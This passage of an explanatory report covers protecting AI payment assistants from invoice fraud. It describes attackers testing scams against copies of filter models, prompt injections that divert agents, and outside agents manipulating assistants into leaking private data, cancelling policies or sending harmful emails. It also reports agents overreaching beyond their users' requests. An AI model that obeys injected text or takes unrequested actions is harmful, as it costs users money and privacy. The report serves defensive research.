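| 100 | 100 hours, or about four days |
| 1,000 | 10 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 hour |
| 100,000 | 6 minutes |

If the million emails in Microsoft's September account had gone out evenly over one day, the provider would have had about 14 minutes to respond. Proofpoint's spam rules, updated every five minutes, could in principle meet that deadline, but BlackBerry's repair to the scoring on its servers took up to three days. Neither figure includes the time taken to notice the problem, which may be the slowest part. People often open their email hours after it arrives, and a company that pays a convincing fake invoice may not discover the fraud until it checks its accounts.

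The fraudster can also avoid the race by sending fewer messages. If he sends a tested invoice to only 100 well-chosen companies and one recipient in 1,000 would report it, there is a 90% chance that nobody does. All 100 gatekeepers let it through, compared with about one in 100 if they were independent. At nearly $50,000 an invoice, he can make a lot of money from a few victims. Pooled reports therefore defend well against cheap mass scams but poorly against small campaigns aimed at wealthy companies.

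A fix may also last only until the next campaign, because a fraudster with a subscription gets it too and can test new drafts against the updated model.

No incident reported in 2026 appears to show one tested scam getting past many users' gatekeepers, so there is no real case for measuring how quickly such an attack spreads or how quickly a provider stops it. Providers could help with the second measurement by publishing how long they take to block a new scam for all their users after it is first delivered.

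## Safeguards that do not depend on the model's judgement

Suppose the email the fraudster tested has got past the bookkeeper's gatekeeper. It seems to come from a supplier she has paid for years. It says the supplier has changed banks and asks her to send the $48,000 she owes to a new account. Whether she loses the money now depends on her payment software, her bank and her habits.

Many of the remaining safeguards are fixed rules, such as "pay only the accounts on this list". Copying a rule helps a fraudster much less than copying a model. By trying 5,000 drafts on a copy of the gatekeeper, he was almost certain to find one that passed. On a copy of the list rule, all 5,000 would fail however he worded them, because the rule checks only the account number and his account isn't on the list.

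An attacker with a copy of the gatekeeper can learn what a rule allows. If he learns that payments under $5,000 need no second check, he can ask for $4,900. A good rule therefore stops him from getting paid even if he knows what it allows.

### A supplier's new bank account

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| A cap of $5,000 a day | A single payment of $48,000 | Instalments, until someone notices |
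| A list of approved accounts | Any payment to the new account | The payment, once someone adds the account to the list |
| A three-day wait for new accounts | An immediate payment | The payment, if nobody checks during the wait |
| A call to the supplier on a known number | The request, when the supplier denies it | Fraud by someone who works for the supplier or controls its phone |
| Sender authentication | Email forged in the supplier's exact domain | Email from a similar domain or the supplier's own hijacked mailbox |
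| A deposit from unknown senders | Cheap mass mailings | Fraud that earns more than the deposit, or comes from a known sender |

A daily spending cap limits the loss to the cap multiplied by the number of days until someone notices. If the supplier asks about its money after two weeks, a cap of $5,000 saves nothing, because the whole $48,000 can leave in ten days. A cap of $1,000 would limit the loss to $14,000, but it would also hold up most of the bookkeeper's real invoices. Caps are better suited to an assistant that makes only small purchases, such as stationery.

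The list of approved accounts is stronger, but this email is an attempt to change the list. If her assistant can edit the list after reading an email, the fraudster only has to make one more request. Changing the list should require something that an email can't supply.

The bookkeeper can check the request by phoning the supplier on a number from an old contract, ignoring any number in the email. A cloned voice helps a fraudster who rings her, but it doesn't let him answer the supplier's phone. Android's check with the bank's own app works on the same principle. The three-day wait helps mainly by giving her time to make the call.

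Sender authentication verifies only which domain an email came from. The sending domain attaches a digital signature to each email, and the recipient's mail server checks it against a key that the domain has published. This check doesn't show that the domain belongs to the supplier, so a fraudster can register a similar name and send validly signed emails from it. If he has broken into the supplier's mailbox, his emails carry the supplier's genuine signature.

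Requiring a deposit from unknown senders is a good defence against untested mass mailings, but private testing largely defeats it. Suppose the deposit is $1, the recipient can keep it if the email is fraudulent, and 1% of the people who receive a fake request for $48,000 pay. An untested email with a 0.1% chance of passing the gatekeeper brings in an average of 0.001 × 0.01 × $48,000, or about 48 cents, which is less than the deposit. If the fraudster first finds an email that passes a surrogate of the gatekeeper, and such emails have a 20% chance of passing the real one, the average rises to $96. A deposit large enough to stop him would also put off honest new suppliers.

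When an AI agent makes the payment, the user can give it a *signed payment authorisation*, a digital document that names the payee's account, the maximum amount and an expiry date. The payment service checks the signature and refuses any payment outside those terms. An agent that obeyed the fraudulent email would have no valid signature for the new account. The safeguard fails if the bookkeeper herself signs an authorisation for that account. No published tests from 2026 appear to measure how much fraud such authorisations prevent.

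### Separating the text from the power to pay

An assistant that reads and pays invoices has to connect untrusted emails to a bank account. The best-known design for doing this safely is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two language models, where only the one that cannot take actions reads untrusted text.

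*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in Willison's own design. Hidden text can't make the first model take an unplanned action, but it can change the details of a planned one, such as the address an assistant sends a document to. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of information came from.

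If the bookkeeper asked a CaMeL assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice, it would work like this:

1. A planning model sees her request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount and account number in a fixed format.
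4. The software labels both values as coming from an email, and the labels carry over to anything calculated from them.
5. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a rule. It then carries out the action, refuses it or asks the bookkeeper.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable rule for step 5, which is never to send money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. A fraudster with an exact copy of the quarantined model could find wording that makes it return any account number he likes. But the number would still be labelled "from an email", so the rule would block the payment.

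A program that took the account number from the bookkeeper's own records would be safer still, because the email could not affect where the money goes. But the amount would still come from the invoice, so Nikolaou and colleagues' rule would block both genuine and fake invoices unless she approved them.

### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging, and hidden instructions meant to divert the assistant. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published results on GPT-4o with those of an undefended assistant. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports results from rerunning the banking tasks on GPT-5.2 with CaMeL's data rules on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares an adapted version of CaMeL with the paper's own defence.

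| Source | Alternative | Tasks completed by the alternative | Tasks completed by CaMeL | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | No defence | 83.0% | 53.6% | 0% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | CaMeL without its data rules | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| *SecureClaw* | The SecureClaw defence | 60.8% | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |

No attack succeeded, but CaMeL left about 50% to 70% of the ordinary tasks unfinished. The banking reruns also suggest that the benchmark can't measure how much protection the data rules add. With the rules off, only 1 of 240 attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded, so the rules prevented one successful attack but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Against an undefended GPT-4o, the attacks in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' test succeeded 57.7% of the time, so separating the two models probably stops most of these attacks. But a fraudster who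 wanted to change an account number would target the part that only the data rules protect.

CaMeL lowers task completion less when the models are better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carry out together. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planning model has to write its whole program before any data has been read. If an email reveals that the task needs an extra step, the program can't add it. The tests had the data rules switched off, so they don't measure how much those rules hinder tasks, which matters most for payments.

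The protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that text one agent had correctly treated as data could reach the next agent as part of its instructions. A version of CaMeL that keeps data and instructions separate between agents stopped the few attacks that had succeeded this way, but its completion rate on the maintenance tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's.

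Software that enforces rules can also have mistakes. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes cases in which CaMeL failed to track that a value came from an untrusted source. A copy would be very useful to a fraudster because a mistake in ordinary software happens the same way every time. But developers can often correct these mistakes completely, unlike a language model's.

### When the user asks the assistant to follow the email

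CaMeL has no good option for some tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* also presents an agent that follows similar rules but lets its planning model choose in advance to trust certain data. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's share. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Both successful attacks involved the same task. The user tells the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, but the attacker has replaced the file with his own payment request, so the agent pays him while doing what the user asked. A rule that tracks the origin of data can't distinguish a genuine file from a fraudulent one, so it must either forbid every payment of this kind or allow the fraudulent one. The same problem occurred in CaMeL's original evaluation.

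The bookkeeper's case is almost identical if she tells her assistant to "pay whatever the supplier's email says". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a related limit: a planner kept away from untrusted text can't do a task whose steps appear only in that text. Willison quotes a 2025 paper on design patterns for secure agents that openly accepts this trade-off and restricts agents so that they can't take on arbitrary tasks. That seems reasonable for the bookkeeper's assistant, which needs to pay known suppliers and can leave changes of bank details to her.

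### Assistants that talk to other agents

Payment rules don't cover everything an assistant can give away. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested what happens when a user's assistant negotiates with an outside agent that offers real help but pursues a hidden aim over several turns. The test used 12 fictional users who wanted to plan a trip, buy a home or arrange insurance. Each assistant could read its user's emails, calendar and financial records and had tools for tasks such as sending email or cancelling a policy.

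Of the 864 attacks, 611 were attempts to extract private information. The other 253 were attempts to make the assistant act against the user's wishes by buying unnecessary extras, cancelling existing plans or sending harmful emails. The table gives success rates for the travel tasks, the only tasks with reported results for all seven models.

| Assistant's model | Attacks on private information | Attacks on actions |
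|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 55.8% | 4.4% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% |

A low figure doesn't always mean good judgement. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave away relatively little, but it also completed only about 65% of the required parts of each travel plan, compared with 97% for GPT-5. Sonnet 4.0 is more encouraging because it completed 95% and still resisted most attempts to misuse its tools. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants may do better.

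Success also depended on the type of attack. These are the results for GPT-5:

| Aim of the attack | Insurance | Property | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending harmful emails | 100% | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Cancelling existing plans | 82.4% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Selling unnecessary extras | 66.1% | 47.8% | 50.0% |

The 100% figure comes from very few attempts. In a typical failure, the outside agent presented a harmful step as routine or as a way to save money, and the assistant didn't check the claim. One user asked their assistant to improve their insurance cover for dangerous sports, and the assistant cancelled it.

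Information leaked most often when it was relevant to the task. In the insurance tasks, attacks on Sonnet 4.0 obtained exact details 94.1% of the time when a vaguer answer would have been useful, but 57.7% of the time when the information was unrelated to insurance. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to consider whether each disclosure was necessary lowered its leak rate in the travel tasks from 67.2% to 43.5%.

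If the bookkeeper's assistant tells an agent claiming to represent a supplier which invoices are due this week, her personalised gatekeeper loses its best private evidence for detecting a fake invoice. Payment caps and payee lists don't prevent this because no money moves. She also can't take the information back, whereas a bank can sometimes recall a payment.

ConVerse had no human approval step, and its assistants had no trusted source for checking the outside agent's claims. Its results therefore show how assistants behave when they rely on their own judgement, without most of the safeguards described here.

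### Filters between agents

One way to reduce these leaks is to control what passes between the assistant and the outside agent. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, placed three filters around a travel-planning assistant:

- The input filter turns the outside agent's messages into a plain list of items, prices, dates and requests, which removes most of the persuasion.
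- The data filter reduces the user's records to what the task needs before the assistant sees them. A medical history might become "avoids gluten".
- The trajectory filter compares each of the assistant's decisions with rules learned from earlier simulations and corrects those that break them.

The researchers ran each attack 40 times on four fictional users, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The table compares an ordinary assistant, one told to be careful, and one with the data and trajectory filters.

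| Attack | Ordinary assistant | Careful instructions | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain medical data | 70% | 35% | 0% |
| Obtain details of past trips | 42% | 15% | 0% |
| Obtain purchase history | 42% | 32% | 2% |
| Obtain calendar entries | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Obtain an access code | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| Have calendar entries deleted | 45% | 22% | 0% |

Attempts to sell extras were harder to stop. Careful instructions left an average of 1.35 unnecessary packages per trip, and all three filters together left 0.40.

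The filters are themselves language models, so they aren't fixed rules in the way a payee list is. However, the data filter never receives the outside agent's messages. A fraudster with a copy of the filter could predict what it would remove, but would have no direct way to send it manipulative text. This protection would be weaker for the bookkeeper, because her records include emails from strangers.

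Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simpler filter that removes suspicious instructions from everything an assistant reads. On AgentDojo, it stopped every attack and let GPT-4o complete 74.1% of ordinary tasks, far more than CaMeL did. They took this partly as evidence that the benchmark's attacks were weak, and built stronger ones. Their caution is justified because adaptive attackers have beaten many filters that read the attacker's own text. A perfect score for such a filter is therefore less reassuring than the same score for a system that checks where an account number came from.

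In the bookkeeper example, an input filter would reduce the fraudulent email to "change of account, new number, payment due", which removes the friendly tone and the urgency but keeps the request.

### When the user approves the payment

A fixed rule often ends by asking the user for approval, so a fraudster can succeed by persuading her. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how often people approve requests they should refuse. They asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which were harmful. Some looked harmless alone and became harmful only because of earlier steps. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send summary totals to an auditor, but the attached file contained the full invoice records.

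| What the volunteers saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

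More information clearly helped, though the last improvement, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance. "Pay supplier $48,000?" gives the bookkeeper too little information. A better question would add that the account differs from the one she has always used and that the new account number came from an email.

Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. If the bookkeeper did the same, she would still approve about one in four fraudulent payments, even if a rule sent her all of them. The volunteers had no money of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful. But they knew their task was to judge requests, and half the requests were harmful, so they had more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one fraud in a hundred requests.

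Software can make some of these decisions without the user. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that records where each file came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. In tests with one agent, the monitor reduced the share of harmful actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

The first evidence on letting users write their own rules is discouraging. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a background in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action, some relied on a second model to review them, and some set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

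The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than having people approve every action, and 14.5 points less than the reviewing model. People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules. The agent in this study overreached without any attacker, so a persuasive fraudster might get even more unwanted actions approved. A rule protects the bookkeeper from her own later judgement only if it forbids an action outright or requires a check, like the phone call, that she can't complete with a click.

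### Too many questions

People approve requests less carefully when they are asked often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identify this *approval fatigue* as a core vulnerability. It also mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of questions in one session. In 31, the request for approval didn't make clear what the action would do.

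*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or deadlines rather than growing trust. A product that stopped asking the bookkeeper about new accounts because she had approved the last 20 might be relying on approvals she gave without reading the requests.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models attention as a limited budget and shows how a system that asks more often can give worse protection. The share of fraud that the user stops is

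share that triggers a question × chance that she refuses.

Suppose the assistant asks about every payment, and the bookkeeper, worn down by the questions, refuses only 10% of the fraudulent ones. If it asks only about payments to new accounts, where 90% of the fraud occurs, and she refuses three-quarters of the fraudulent ones, she stops about 68% of all fraud. These numbers are invented, and the paper's results come from modelling, not tests on people, but the incident reports also suggest that asking more selectively stops more fraud.

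Systems like CaMeL can ask fewer questions because they track which actions depend on untrusted text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on AgentDojo. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked about every important action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. One that kept untrusted text away from its planner needed about 19, and one that also took the rules into account when planning needed about 17.

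Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would refuse every harmful request, but Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did not. The design by Kolluri and colleagues also lets a user approve a whole email as trustworthy, so that the agent can carry out ten tasks in it without asking about each one. This saves time with a genuine to-do list, but if the bookkeeper approved the fraudulent email this way, she would remove the label that was protecting her from the new account number.
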